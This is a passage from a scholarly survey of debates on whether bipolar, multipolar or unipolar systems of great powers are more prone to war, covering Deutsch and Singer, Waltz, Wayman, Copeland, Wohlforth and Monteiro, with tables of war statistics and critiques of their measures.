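Their first argument concerns the number of possible relationships. Among *n* powers there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Two powers form only one pair, so every dispute sets the same two countries against each other. Among five powers there are ten pairs, and a country's opponent on one question may be its partner on the next, which gives both a reason not to let a quarrel go too far. Egypt and Saudi Arabia, for instance, backed opposite sides in Yemen's civil war in the 1960s but were both hostile to Israel.

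The second argument is that a government can follow only so much of what happens abroad. Among *n* powers, a government that divides its attention equally gives each rival 1/(*n* − 1) of it, which is all of it with two powers, half with three and a quarter with five. Deutsch and Singer suggested that a country must give a rival some minimum share of its attention before it will move towards armed conflict. They also had in mind the arms-race model of the British mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson, in which each country arms in response to the other's weapons. A government watching four rivals should respond less strongly to any one of them.

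With more powers, each rival gets less attention, but there are also more pairs that could go to war. Which effect is larger depends on how the risk of war varies with attention. One possibility is that the risk within a pair is proportional to the share of attention that each side gives the other. Another is that a war requires both sides to be preoccupied with each other, so the risk is proportional to the product of the two shares. The table sets the total risk with two powers at 1 in both cases.

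| Great powers | Pairs | Attention per rival | Total risk if proportional to attention | Total risk if proportional to the product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 50% | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 10 | 25% | 2.5 | 0.63 |

On the first assumption, a world of five powers is two and a half times as dangerous as a world of two, and on the second it is more than a third safer. Deutsch and Singer's minimum share favours five powers even more strongly. If a country must give a rival at least 30 per cent of its attention before it will fight, five powers that divide their attention equally will never fight. Their case for many powers thus depends on a claim about how governments behave that arithmetic cannot establish.

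Governments do not divide their attention equally, either. In 1914 France watched Germany far more closely than it watched Italy. Once five powers have formed two hostile alliances, each power can concentrate on the opposing alliance much as it would on a single enemy, which removes most of the benefit of having five.

Deutsch and Singer thought that a system of many powers would eventually destroy itself, because some members would drop out even if they all followed balance-of-power policies. Their notes cite the historian Arnold Toynbee on the city states of Italy, whose number fell from 70 or 80 in 1300 to ten in 1527. They still judged a world of two tight blocs to be much less stable, in both the short run and the long run. They saw the world moving from two powers in the early 1950s towards several in the 1960s. They hoped this change might give people time to find a better basis for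 order, if governments could slow the spread of nuclear weapons.

### Waltz's case for two

Waltz (1964), in *The Stability of a Bipolar World*, argued instead that two great powers are safer than many, and he developed the argument in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) and later essays. He reasoned that when there are only two great powers, each knows where the main danger lies. If several powers face a growing threat, each can hope that another will deal with it. During the Czechoslovak crisis of 1938, the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, could speak of a quarrel in a faraway country between people of whom the British knew nothing. Waltz points out that Truman could not say the same about the Koreans when North Korea invaded the South in 1950. A gain for one superpower looked like a loss for the other, so the United States had to respond.

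For this reason Waltz saw the frequent crises of the Cold War as a good sign. A crisis occurs when one state resists a change that another is trying to make. The United States responded to communist guerrillas in Greece with the Truman Doctrine, a promise of aid to threatened governments, and the Soviet Union responded to plans for a West German state by blockading Berlin. Waltz thought an absence of crises would have been more worrying, because it could mean that a state was getting its way unopposed until only a large war would stop it, as Hitler did before 1939.

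Waltz also thought that two superpowers could judge each other's strength more accurately, because they balanced mainly by building up their own forces, which he called internal balancing, rather than by finding allies, which he called external balancing. According to *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (Waltz 1981), in 1978 the Soviet Union accounted for more than 90 per cent of the Warsaw Pact's military spending and the United States for about 60 per cent of NATO's. West Germany, the second-largest contributor to NATO, accounted for 11.5 per cent. An American planner could therefore estimate most of the balance by counting Soviet and American forces. Before 1914 a German planner also had to guess whether Britain would fight and whether Italy would keep its promises.

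Weak allies also have less power to drag a superpower into a war. When Austria-Hungary moved against Serbia in 1914, Germany had to support it, because Austria-Hungary's collapse would have left Germany alone between France and Russia. Waltz contrasts this with 1956, when Britain and France attacked Egypt after it nationalised the Suez Canal. They too tried to present their strongest ally with a fait accompli, but the United States opposed them and put heavy financial pressure on Britain. It could do this because Britain and France needed American protection much more than the United States needed theirs.

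Waltz concluded from the two cases that when there are many powers, alliances are flexible, since any state may change sides, but strategy is rigid, because each state has to keep its partners happy. When there are two, alliances are rigid and the two powers are freer to choose their strategy. He also gave an economic reason for thinking two powers safer. Great powers tend to be larger when there are fewer of them, and a country the size of a continent depends less on trade. The United States and the Soviet Union did little business with each other, so they had few commercial disputes.

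Waltz conceded that two superpowers might overreact to each other, but he thought miscalculation, the typical error in a world of many powers, was worse because it can end in a war among great powers. Overreaction, he wrote, at worst wastes money on unnecessary arms and perhaps leads to limited wars. Those wars were limited only from the superpowers' point of view, since millions of people died in Korea and Vietnam. His argument concerns the risk of a general war, so someone could accept all of it and still doubt that a bipolar world is safer for people outside the two strongest countries.

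### The same complexity, opposite conclusions

Both sides agreed that international politics gets more complicated as the number of great powers grows. The complexity grows even faster than the number of pairs of powers. If each power can join one side, join the other or stay neutral, there is only one possible line-up for a war with two powers, but there are six with three powers and ninety with five. In 2000 Waltz still argued that competition among many powers is harder because their relative strength is much more uncertain.

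Deutsch and Singer disagreed with Waltz about how leaders would respond to this complexity. Deutsch and Singer expected it to spread hostility thinly, so that no quarrel became an obsession, while Waltz expected leaders to make mistakes. Bueno de Mesquita (1978), in *Systemic Polarization and the Occurrence and Duration of War*, found that the whole debate rested on an unstated assumption that leaders facing uncertainty either generally become cautious or generally become reckless. Ninety possible line-ups would give cautious leaders a reason to stay at peace, but reckless leaders would be tempted by each line-up in which they might win. Bueno de Mesquita thought it more likely that some leaders are cautious, some are reckless, and most are somewhere in between, in which case the number of powers alone should have no consistent effect.

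The political scientist Richard Rosecrance took an intermediate position in 1966. According to Haas's summary, Rosecrance thought that a bipolar world has many crises and no neutral ground to compete for, and that its leading powers are so eager to expand that they will take great risks. In a multipolar world he expected more conflicts but fewer arms races and less obsession with any single enemy. The outcome of each conflict would be harder to predict, and its significance for the overall balance of power would be less clear.

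Rosecrance therefore recommended a mixture, which he called "bi-multipolarity". Two superpowers would keep order in regional conflicts, and several lesser powers would act as buffers and mediators between them. The scheme is attractive but hard to disprove, since almost any world with two strong states and some independent middle powers would fit it. He also made the more specific claim that no détente was possible in a bipolar world, but within a few years the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating limits on their missiles.

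### What the statistical tests found

By the late 1960s researchers had begun to test these arguments on historical data. Most used figures on wars, alliances and national capabilities since 1816 from the Correlates of War project, which Singer had started at the University of Michigan.

Singer, Stuart Bremer and John Stuckey published an early test in 1972, covering 1820 to 1965. They measured each major power's share of the group's total population, industry and military strength, and calculated how unequal the shares were. Their index of concentration is the square root of (Σ*s*² − 1/*n*) / (1 − 1/*n*), where *s* is each power's share and *n* is the number of powers. The index is 0 when all the powers are equal and 1 when one has everything. They compared it with the amount of war in the following five years, counted in nation-months. A war in which three countries each fight for ten months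 counts as thirty.

In the nineteenth century, there was less war when power was more evenly spread, as the classical writers would have expected, but in the twentieth there was less war when power was more concentrated.

This was not quite a test of whether two powers are safer than many, because the index does not measure bipolarity. If five powers hold 40, 40, 10, 5 and 5 per cent of all capabilities, the index is about 0.41. If one power holds 80 per cent and the other four hold 5 per cent each, it rises to 0.75, although that world is closer to unipolarity. If only two powers exist and they are equal, the purest form of bipolarity, the index is zero.

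Bueno de Mesquita studied wars over a century and a half and divided polarity into three parts: the number of poles, how tightly each bloc's members were bound together, and how separate the blocs were from one another. He found no support for the existing hypotheses, but in the twentieth century the outbreak and length of wars were closely linked to increases in the tightness of the blocs. This fitted his view that leaders are uncertain when the system is changing, and that any settled arrangement becomes familiar.

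In *Bipolarity and War* (1984), Wayman argued that the two sides were partly talking about different things. "Bipolar" can mean that two countries hold most of the power, or that countries have gathered into two hostile alliances. Waltz's argument was mainly about power, while Deutsch and Singer's argument about shifting partnerships was mainly about alliances, so both could be right. European history since 1919 includes an example of each combination of power and alliance structure.

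| | Two hostile blocs | No division into two blocs |
|---|---|---|
| Two states much stronger than the rest | Early 1950s | Early 1970s |
| Power spread among more states | Second World War | 1920s |

Wayman tested the idea on the major powers from 1815 to 1965, taking measurements about every five years and comparing them with the wars of the next five. He measured power with the index of Singer, Bremer and Stuckey and with the share of capabilities held by the two strongest states. For alliances, he counted any set of major powers that all had defence pacts with one another as a bloc, added the number of powers outside any bloc, and divided the total by the number of major powers. In 1955 the United States, Britain and France formed one bloc. If the Soviet Union and China formed another, there were two blocs among five major powers, and the score would be 0.4. A score of 1 means there were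 no blocs.

The two kinds of polarity were almost unrelated over the whole period, with a correlation of 0.01 between the alliance score and the share held by the top two powers.

Wayman called the distribution of power bipolar when the two strongest states held more than half of the major powers' capabilities. By that definition, the system was multipolar 34 per cent of the time, and 27 per cent of the wars began in those years, so wars were no more frequent under multipolarity, but they were much larger. Three-quarters of the wars that began under multipolarity were of high magnitude, including both world wars, while three-quarters of those that began under bipolarity were of low magnitude. These findings contradict Haas, who had concluded that bipolar systems have fewer but longer wars, and Rosecrance, who thought that conflicts in a multipolar world would be more numerous but perhaps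 less significant.

The dividing line of one half is low, since any two of five equal powers would hold 40 per cent. The world was bipolar by Wayman's standard for about two-thirds of the years from 1815 to 1965. The Cold War covers only the last two decades of that period, so most of his bipolar years come from a time that other political scientists call multipolar. This helps in one way, because nuclear weapons cannot explain the whole result, but it also makes the result weak evidence about bipolarity as Waltz understood it, with two states far ahead of everyone else.

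The findings on alliances again differed by century. In the twentieth century, when the major powers became less divided into blocs from one period to the next, the amount of war tended to fall, with a correlation of −0.56. In the nineteenth, a loosening of the blocs tended to come before larger wars, with a correlation of 0.31. Wayman suggested that nineteenth-century governments expecting war may have left their alliances to keep their options open, but he had no measure of hostility, so he could not test this.

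In the twentieth century, the two kinds of bipolarity had opposite effects. Wars were smaller when power was concentrated in two states, but there was more war when states were divided into two blocs. Wayman concluded that the safest arrangement for the nuclear age was two dominant powers with loose, overlapping alliances, as in the early 1970s.

None of Wayman's correlations explains even half of the variation in the amount of war, and the −0.56 explains only about 31 per cent. The results also depend heavily on how one counts. A 1975 study by Bueno de Mesquita included all states and found that more opportunities for interaction among blocs went with more war, the reverse of Deutsch and Singer's hypothesis. Its data for 1960 contained eleven blocs, one of which consisted of Finland and Mongolia. Because each pair of blocs counted as one opportunity, that bloc raised the total from 45 to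 55, as much as NATO did. Wayman compared his own measure with eight earlier ones and found that some were negatively correlated with others, although all were supposed to describe how far alliances had divided the world.

Bueno de Mesquita (1978) and Wayman do agree that blocs tightened before the large wars of the twentieth century. But governments that expect a war look for allies, so the tightening may have helped cause the wars, or it may only have been a sign that people expected them.

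### The long peace

By the 1980s the Cold War itself seemed to be the strongest evidence for Waltz's position. The United States and the Soviet Union had been bitter rivals for forty years without going to war with each other. In 1986 the historian John Lewis Gaddis called this period "the long peace". He gave bipolarity part of the credit, but he also pointed to nuclear weapons, satellites that let each side count the other's missiles, and the two countries' lack of economic dependence on each other. The two countries had also developed unwritten rules, such as respecting each other's spheres of influence and avoiding direct combat between their forces, although they broke the second rule when Soviet pilots secretly fought American ones over Korea.

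In a passage quoted in an essay on the website E-IR, Gaddis listed the period's limited wars, revolutions, and ethnic and religious violence, and asked whether it was a stretch to call the period a peace. He used the word to mean only that the international system had survived without a general war.

The political scientist Jack Levy calculated from the previous five centuries that the chance of forty-four years without a war among the leading states was about one in two hundred. Siverson and Ward (2002), in *The Long Peace*, thought such a peace much less remarkable. They took every pair of major powers from 1816 to 2000 and counted how often a pair had stayed at peace for forty-two years, the time from the Berlin crisis of 1947 to the fall of the Berlin Wall. They found 881 overlapping forty-two-year periods and 2,660 pair-years of peace, and treated the ratio as a probability of about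 one-third. Some of the pairs were far from friendly. Britain and France went 125 years without a war despite two arms races, and in the 1860s the British built coastal forts because they feared a French invasion.

Their figure shows that a long peace between two particular states is not unusual, even if they distrust each other, but not that a long peace among all the great powers is common. That would require every pair to stay at peace in the same years, which is much less likely when there are many pairs.

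Siverson and Ward also addressed that point, using Deutsch and Singer's formula for pairs. The Correlates of War project lists four major powers in 1947 and five from 1950, when it added China, so the number of pairs rose from six to ten. The yearly number of pairs averaged 19.9 from 1871 to 1913, another period without a general war in Europe, compared with 11.8 from 1947 to 2000. The earlier peace was arguably more impressive, because it had more opportunities to break down and lasted about as long.

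The length of the Cold War peace also depends on whether China was a major power in 1950, because American, British and French troops fought Chinese ones in Korea. If it was, the long peace began only in 1953. Siverson and Ward count 78 months of war between pairs of major powers in 1816–1913, out of 1,476 pair-years, and 99 months in 1947–89, out of 628. On those figures, a pair of major powers was at war about 0.4 per cent of the time in the first period and 1.3 per cent, or three times as much, in the second. However, the comparison favours the multipolar era because it stops in 1913, leaving out the First World War. That war ended the system that had kept the peace since 1871, whereas the Cold War ended without a world war.

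A defender of Waltz could fairly add that China was not a pole, and that the only two poles fought no declared war with each other. But this leaves a single pair of states as evidence, and Siverson and Ward note that the United States and Russia had not fought each other in the century and a half before the Cold War either.

### Two changes at once

Even if the long peace was exceptional, that would not show that bipolarity caused it. Waltz himself named the two biggest changes in world politics after 1945 as the shift from many great powers to two and the introduction of nuclear weapons. These changes came within a few years of each other, and bipolarity and nuclear weapons then coexisted until the Soviet Union collapsed. To separate their effects, one would want to observe a modern world with two great powers and no nuclear weapons, or one with five great powers and nuclear weapons, but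 neither existed. Writers who later used the Cold War as a model for AI rivalry inherited this problem.

Deutsch and Singer at least acknowledged, in a note to their article, that their argument did not take account of radical changes in the number or effectiveness of weapons. In 1981 Waltz discussed bipolarity first and called nuclear weapons the second force for peace, but by 1988 he found it difficult to believe that bipolarity alone explained the long peace, since in earlier times one or another of the Cold War's crises might well have led to war. He wrote that the probability of major war among states with nuclear weapons "approaches zero", and he did not limit this claim to two such states.

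That was a large concession for a neorealist, because Waltz now said that a change at the level of individual states, their possession of nuclear weapons, had dramatically reduced an effect of the international system's structure. If nuclear weapons make major war so unlikely by themselves, the number of great powers matters much less than he had argued in 1964.

Nuclear weapons also change the effect of uncertainty, which was central to Waltz's dispute with Deutsch and Singer. Suppose a government would gain *G* from a successful attack and lose *L* from a failed one. Attacking is worthwhile only if the chance of success is greater than *L* / (*G* + *L*). If the loss would about equal the gain, the threshold is about 50 per cent, and a leader who misjudges an alliance or an army may easily think the odds are good enough. If the loss would be a hundred times the gain, the threshold is about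 99 per cent. Waltz likewise argued that a country in a conventional world can sensibly attack if it thinks success is probable, but in a nuclear world only if it thinks success is assured. The uncertainty he considered dangerous among many conventional powers therefore becomes a reason for caution when they have nuclear weapons. This makes his main objection to a multipolar world weakest where every great power can retaliate with nuclear weapons after an attack.

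Some critics thought the peace had causes other than the number of powers and nuclear weapons. In 1994 Richard Ned Lebow argued in *The long peace, the end of the cold war* that realist accounts of the period were weak in their concepts and evidence. He argued that fear of what anarchy might bring had led important states to change their behaviour deliberately, and that the industrial democracies had formed a community whose members no longer feared one another's arms. His argument is more convincing for France and West Germany than for the two superpowers, which went on aiming missiles at each other. Waltz himself allowed for a further cause, the memory of the Second World War. He thought it would have made both superpowers try hard to avoid another world war even if they had had only conventional weapons.

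### Would more nuclear states be safer?

Waltz concluded in his 1981 essay, subtitled "More May Be Better", that if nuclear weapons made two rivals careful, they might do the same for others. Deutsch and Singer had wanted governments to slow the spread of nuclear weapons, and Wayman later warned that their spread might upset a stable balance between two powers. Waltz expected them to spread slowly in any case. Counting India and Israel, seven states had acquired them in thirty-five years, and he thought there would someday be ten, twelve or eighteen nuclear states.

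Waltz did not think this would turn a bipolar world into a multipolar one. The bomb alone does not make a state a great power, and only the United States and the Soviet Union had all the other capabilities of one. Several middling countries could not become a third great power by pooling their arsenals, because the quality of warheads, missiles and warning systems matters more than their number. A decision to use the weapons could also be suicidal, and no country would leave that decision to its allies. The French president Charles de Gaulle had often made this point, and Waltz agreed.

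Waltz separated two ways of dissuading an attacker. A country can build defences so strong that an attack would fail, as France tried with the Maginot Line, or it can threaten a punishment that would outweigh anything the attacker could gain. Only the second is deterrence in the strict sense, and a country can practise it without being able to defend itself.

He argued that this kind of deterrence removes several of the usual reasons for war. The more a state wins against a nuclear power, the closer it gets to provoking retaliation, so it can hope only for small gains, which are hardly worth the risk. A state that relies on deterrence does not need territory as a buffer. The defender usually cares more about keeping its land than the attacker does about taking it, which makes the threat to retaliate more believable. Governments are also more careful when mistakes could do more damage. Waltz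 contrasted the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 with the Crimean War, which Britain and France blundered into in 1854 with vague aims and little information because they expected an easy victory.

He also thought that states had less need to compare nuclear forces than conventional ones. In 1906 the British battleship *Dreadnought* made older battleships obsolete because battleships had to fight each other. Missiles do not fight other missiles, so a better Soviet missile did not make an American one useless. Waltz recognised that this would hold only until someone found an effective defence against missiles.

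Waltz complained that people who worried about the spread of nuclear weapons expected an unhappy future from a happy past. But most of that past involved two large, distant countries with stable governments and, eventually, well-protected weapons. A new nuclear state might have a few exposed missiles and a hostile neighbour minutes away. That neighbour would have a reason to strike first, and Waltz acknowledged that a nuclear power might be tempted to destroy a weaker country's new arsenal before it grew. He also assumed that governments control their weapons and weigh consequences sensibly, which Scott Sagan disputed in a well-known reply. Waltz's argument is weaker for countries still building forces that could survive an attack than for those that already have them.

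### Copeland's case against bipolar stability

In the 1990s the political scientist Dale Copeland objected that the belief in bipolar stability rested on a single case, the Cold War. He argued that, other things being equal, major war may be more likely in a bipolar world than in a multipolar one.

In Copeland's theory, the state most likely to begin a major war is one that is still very strong but expects to decline, because it would rather fight now than later. Whether it can risk this depends on how many other great powers there are. If five powers each have a fifth of the total military strength, a declining power that attacks one of them may face a coalition four times as strong as itself. Even if it fights its victims one at a time and wins, it will be weaker afterwards than the powers that stayed out. Copeland therefore expected a state in a multipolar system to start a major war only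 if it was much stronger than each of the others. When there are only two powers, a declining state that is equal to its rival has about an even chance of winning, and no other great power is left to take advantage of its exhaustion. It may attack even when it is somewhat weaker.

The features of bipolarity that Waltz considered reassuring can also encourage preventive war. Each superpower knows exactly who threatens it, but it can also see exactly who is overtaking it, and no third great power can save the victim of an attack. Proposals for preventive war in the late 1940s followed this reasoning, since the United States then had one serious rival and could expect its advantage to shrink. The United States did not attack, which is evidence against a simple version of the theory, although its small atomic arsenal and Truman's aversion to the bomb help explain why.

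To look beyond the Cold War, Copeland turned to older rivalries, including those of Sparta with Athens and Carthage with Rome. Each ended in a major war, and no nuclear weapons complicate the comparison. But these systems may not have been bipolar. Wayman had used the war between Athens and Sparta as an example of the dangers of multipolarity, because both cities depended on allies for their security. When Sparta's ally Corinth quarrelled with Corcyra, a friend of Athens, neither leading city felt able to let its partner lose. The war counts against Waltz if Athens and Sparta were the only powers that mattered, but if Corinth's wealth and Corcyra's navy could tip the balance, the system was multipolar, like Europe in 1914, and the war supports him.

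## 1990–2011: A world with one superpower

By the time Copeland wrote about the dangers of two great powers, only one was left. The Soviet Union gave up control of its client states in eastern Europe in 1989 and broke up in December 1991, without a war with the United States. Hardly anyone had worked out how a world with one great power would behave. Waltz had written in *Theory of International Politics* that a system in which states must protect themselves needs at least two great powers. Monteiro observes that Waltz's theory therefore doesn't cover a system with one. Jervis, in *Unipolarity*, found neither a powerful theory of the subject nor much evidence about it.

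This was a serious gap because neorealists explain international order mainly by balancing. If the United States had no equal, either other states would soon create a counterweight or the theory had overstated how strongly states are driven to balance.

The collapse also undermined Waltz's claim that a world of two great powers is stable. In 1964 he used "stable" to mean both peaceful and long-lasting, but in 1979 he used it to mean only long-lasting. The bipolar system lasted about 45 years, while the multipolar one before it had lasted about three centuries. In 1993 Waltz accepted that the bipolar world had been less stable than the multipolar one, though more peaceful.

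Waltz nevertheless thought events had confirmed his theory. In 1988 he had written that the Cold War would last as long as the bipolar structure did, and the two ended together. The prediction was a modest success, since anyone who blamed the Cold War on the rivalry of two superpowers would have expected the same. The theory did not explain why the Soviet Union gave up its position without a fight. Waltz himself said that Soviet officials had tried to save their country's rank by reforming its economy, and had failed.

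### What scholars predicted

In *The Unipolar Moment*, published in the winter of 1990–91, the American columnist Charles Krauthammer argued that the world had become unipolar and would stay so for decades. Most commentators in 1990 expected power to spread to Japan, Germany, China and a weakened Soviet Union. Krauthammer thought great powers equal to the United States would probably appear in another generation or so. The title has misled some readers, because "moment" suggests a much shorter period than he predicted.

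In *Back to the Future*, Mearsheimer (1990) made a darker prediction, though only about Europe. If Soviet forces left eastern Europe, American and British forces left the Continent, and NATO and the Warsaw Pact stopped working as alliances, Europe would have five major powers: Germany, France, Britain, the Soviet Union and perhaps Italy. He expected that Europe to be less violent than in 1900–45 but substantially more violent than during the Cold War, when two small wars, in Hungary and Cyprus, killed probably no more than 15,000 people.

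Mearsheimer attributed the Cold War peace to bipolarity, to the rough military equality of the superpowers, and to their nuclear arsenals. He argued that all three would disappear from central Europe if the superpowers left. He therefore recommended that Germany acquire nuclear weapons, under careful management, and that the United States not withdraw completely.

Europe did become more violent. The wars that followed the break-up of Yugoslavia killed more than 100,000 people. But they grew out of the collapse of one state rather than rivalry among the major powers, and Mearsheimer's conditions never came about. NATO survived and took in new members, and in 2000 the United States still had about 100,000 troops in western Europe. The 1990s therefore did not test his prediction. NATO's survival did count against Waltz, who had expected the alliance to dwindle and disappear after the Cold War.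 He later said it had survived because the United States wanted to keep it.

The political scientist Christopher Layne made the most precise prediction in *The Unipolar Illusion* (1993), which said that unipolarity would give way to multipolarity between 2000 and 2010. He relied on two earlier cases of a state far more powerful than the rest, France in the late seventeenth century and Britain in the mid-nineteenth. New great powers rose against both, including Germany and the United States in the British case. However, Monteiro classes the France of Louis XIV as part of a bipolar or unbalanced multipolar system, because at least one other state had comparable power of a different kind. If he is right, the French case is weak evidence about a true unipole.

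In 1993 Waltz wrote that bipolarity had survived in an altered form, because Russia could still defend itself and no new great power had emerged. By 2000 he called the system unipolar.

### Wohlforth and the threshold for balancing

By the end of the 1990s, no coalition had formed against the United States. In *The Stability of a Unipolar World*, Wohlforth (1999) wrote that two states "measured up" as superpowers in 1990 and that one of them was gone (quoted in Monteiro). He argued that unipolarity was durable and peaceful, and that a coalition against the United States was unlikely to form for a long time.

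Wohlforth accepted that states care about power, but argued that balancing requires sacrifices and that states will not attempt it when they have no chance of succeeding. He set out the reasoning most fully in a later chapter, *U.S. Strategy in a Unipolar World* (2002). Any state benefits when others contain a dominant power, so each would rather leave the work to its neighbours. Governments also tend to worry more about nearby rivals than about the global balance, and an alliance strong enough to stop a dominant power restricts its members' freedom.

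Even in Europe, where balance-of-power theory began, balancing often failed. By May 1811, five coalitions against Napoleon had collapsed. Austria and Prussia had become French satellites, and Russia was working with Napoleon, though it could have joined Britain against him. The coalition that finally won formed only after Napoleon had invaded Russia and after the campaigns there and in Spain had shown that France was weaker than other governments had believed.

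Wohlforth concluded that in every system, a stronger leading state gives the others more reason to unite only up to a threshold, beyond which further strength discourages them because resistance has become hopeless. He gave no formula, but a simple one shows how the threshold depends on cooperation. Let *s* be the leading state's share of the great powers' total capabilities, and *e* the fraction of their combined strength that the others can use against it. They can match the leader only if *e* × (1 − *s*) is at least *s*, so *s* can be at most *e* / (1 + *e*). The threshold is 50 per cent with perfect cooperation, but falls to 33 per cent if rivalries and delays waste half the coalition's strength.

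Wohlforth's figures for the world's seven most powerful states around 2000 put the United States above or close to both levels. It accounted for:

- 55 per cent of their military spending
- 80 per cent of their military research and development
- 43 per cent of their economic output
- 40 per cent of their high-technology production
- 50 per cent of their total research and development

Even a perfect coalition of the other six powers would have fallen short of the United States in military spending. They could have matched its economic output only by using at least 75 per cent of their combined strength, and four of the six (Britain, France, Germany and Japan) were US allies.

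The American lead was also unusually broad. Brooks and Wohlforth (2002) note in *American Primacy in Perspective* that Britain led the world in trade and sea power after the Napoleonic Wars, but France and Russia both spent more on their armed forces and had more soldiers. In the early 1870s Britain produced 24 per cent of the leading powers' output, but the United States already produced as much. Around 2002 the United States led in every major category of power while spending only about 3.5 per cent of its output on defence.

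Geography also helped discourage challenges to the United States. Oceans separate it from the other great powers, which are close to one another. If China or Japan had armed on a scale that could challenge the United States, it would have frightened its neighbours first. A challenger also had to overturn an existing order. Brooks and Wohlforth found several cases in which a coalition had stopped a state from becoming dominant, but none in which weaker states had joined to bring down a state that was already dominant.

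Military budgets in the late 1990s were mostly consistent with this. In constant prices, French spending fell from $49 billion in 1995 to $40 billion in 2000, and British and German spending also fell. China was the exception. Its estimated spending rose from $15 billion in 1996 to $23 billion in 2000, but was still only about 8 per cent of American spending. A single decade was too short to tell whether this rise was the start of balancing or ordinary growth.

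Wohlforth thought the main threat to unipolarity was that the United States might withdraw from world affairs. Charles Kupchan, in *Hollow Hegemony or Stable Multipolarity?* (2002), thought this was already happening. During the Kosovo war of 1999, the House of Representatives split 213 to 213 on a resolution to endorse the bombing, although no American had yet been killed. Kupchan expected American voters to tire of foreign commitments and Europe to become a separate centre of power, which would end unipolarity without any coalition against the United States. Wohlforth's argument about incentives cannot rule this out, because it only concerns what other states can do and doesn't address what Americans will want.

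### Waltz's answer: balancing tomorrow

Waltz did not dispute the size of the American lead, but in 2000 he replied that unipolarity is the least durable arrangement of power, for two reasons. A dominant state weakens itself by taking on too many tasks abroad. And even if it behaves well, weaker states cannot be sure that it will continue to do so, so they have reason to build up their strength.

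Waltz explained the delay by the way the Cold War ended. The coalitions that won earlier great wars contained several great powers, which could quickly turn against one another. The Soviet collapse left no power comparable in size to the United States, so new rivals had to grow. He named the European Union or a German-led coalition, China, Japan and, later, Russia as candidates. He thought American policy was speeding up the process, because NATO expansion pushed Russia towards China.

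His forecasts for individual countries have a mixed record. He correctly expected China to become a great power almost without trying, since growth of 7 to 9 per cent a year doubles an economy in eight to ten years. He thought Japan was closer than China to great-power status in 2000 and would eventually want nuclear weapons, but it still has none. His doubts about European unity have held up better, since European countries still run their own armed forces.

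Waltz admitted that his theory could not predict when a balance would return, and he added that it did not require states to balance always, or even usually. This makes the theory hard to test, because no decade without balancing can refute it. Layne's forecast was easier to check. In *The Unipolar Illusion Revisited* (2006), he acknowledged that no new great power had yet emerged to balance the United States militarily, but maintained that the end of the unipolar moment was coming.

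### Who still fights when there is one great power?

Wohlforth thought unipolarity was peaceful because it removed two old causes of war, the struggle for leadership and balance-of-power politics among major states. Monteiro agreed in 2011 that great powers cannot fight one another when there is only one, but objected that little follows from this about other wars. During the Cold War, a small state in dispute with one superpower could look to the other for help. That might produce a confrontation between the superpowers, but it also gave the small state some protection. In a unipolar world it has no such sponsor, so it must give in or find its own way to resist.

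The wars that follow depend on what the unipole does. If it defends the status quo, small states that do not trust it may arm themselves, perhaps with nuclear weapons, and the unipole may attack to stop them. Others may attempt a small change to the status quo without knowing whether the unipole will tolerate it, as Iraq did when it seized Kuwait in 1990. If the unipole tries to change the status quo in its favour, as the United States did in Afghanistan and Iraq after 2001, it gives small states even more reason to resist. If it withdraws, other states, including nuclear-armed ones, may fight among themselves because no one restrains them. Monteiro expected a unipole to begin with one of the first two policies and perhaps to withdraw later, when the wars became too expensive.

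Monteiro supported the argument with a count of interstate wars. A "great-power year" is one year for one great power, so the 44 years from 1946 to 1989, with two superpowers, count as 88 great-power years. The figures below are Monteiro's, except for the last row, which divides his number of wars by the number of calendar years.

| | Multipolar, 1816–1945 | Bipolar, 1946–89 | Unipolar, 1990–2011 |
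|---|---|---|---|
| Great-power years | 791 | 88 | 22 |
| Great-power years at war | 143 (18%) | 14 (16%) | 13 (59%) |
| New wars involving a great power | 33 | 3 | 4 |
| New wars per great-power year | 4.2% | 3.4% | 18.2% |
| New wars per calendar year | 25% | 7% | 18% |

The arithmetic is correct. The 13 years under unipolarity are 1991 (Kuwait), 1999 (Kosovo) and 2001–11 (Afghanistan, and Iraq from 2003). But Monteiro describes the 4.2, 3.4 and 18.2 per cent as the chance that a war would break out in any given year, which is true only of the 18.2 per cent. Before 1945 there were usually about six great powers, each of which could start or join a war. New wars involving a great power were more frequent per calendar year in the multipolar period than in the unipolar one.

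The share of years at war has a similar weakness. It measures how often a typical great power was at war, and the Soviet Union's quieter record lowers the bipolar average. American troops fought in Korea in 1950–53 and in Vietnam in 1965–73, which is 13 of the 44 bipolar years, or 30 per cent. The United States was therefore at war about twice as often after the Cold War as during it, rather than nearly four times as often. The bipolar total of 14 years is also too small to include both these 13 years and the 11 calendar years of the Soviet war in Afghanistan. Adding the Afghan war would raise the bipolar share from 16 to 28 per cent.

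Wohlforth (2012) praised Monteiro's theory but rejected its claim that unipolarity is especially prone to war. He called the figures "a very convoluted way to say 'Iraq and Afghanistan'". Both conflicts began as invasions but soon became civil wars in which American forces helped a recognised government against insurgents. If we count only the years of the four initial attacks, the United States was at war in 4 of the 22 years (18 per cent), about the same share as for great powers in the earlier periods.

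Wohlforth also pointed out that by most measures, such as the number of wars or an individual's chance of being killed in one, the years after 1990 were unusually peaceful for the world as a whole. This is good evidence against a general claim that unipolarity means more war, but it does not show that unipolarity caused the peace, since nuclear weapons and the spread of democracy could also have contributed. It also does not refute Monteiro's more limited point, much of which Wohlforth accepted. Wohlforth's earlier theory had covered only conflict among major powers, and it depended on the United States choosing to stay involved.

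### Has unipolarity ended?

Whether the world was unipolar depends partly on the definition. Samuel Huntington argued in 1999 that a true unipole could settle important international questions alone, and that the United States could not. Krauthammer (2002), in *The Unipolar Moment Revisited*, dismissed this as a standard "not for unipolarity but for divinity".

As China rose, Brooks and Wohlforth themselves came to regard "unipolarity" as inadequate for measuring change since 1991, because it had no place for a country that was far ahead of every other state except the United States. They still held that only the United States could be a superpower for a long time to come. In *The Myth of Multipolarity* (2023), they added that other states were still not seriously balancing against it. In *The Long Unipolar Moment?* (2023), the political scientist Joshua Shifrinson replied that a great power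 does not need the best technology, only enough technology of adequate quality. Russia, for example, was backward in 1914 but was still a great power.

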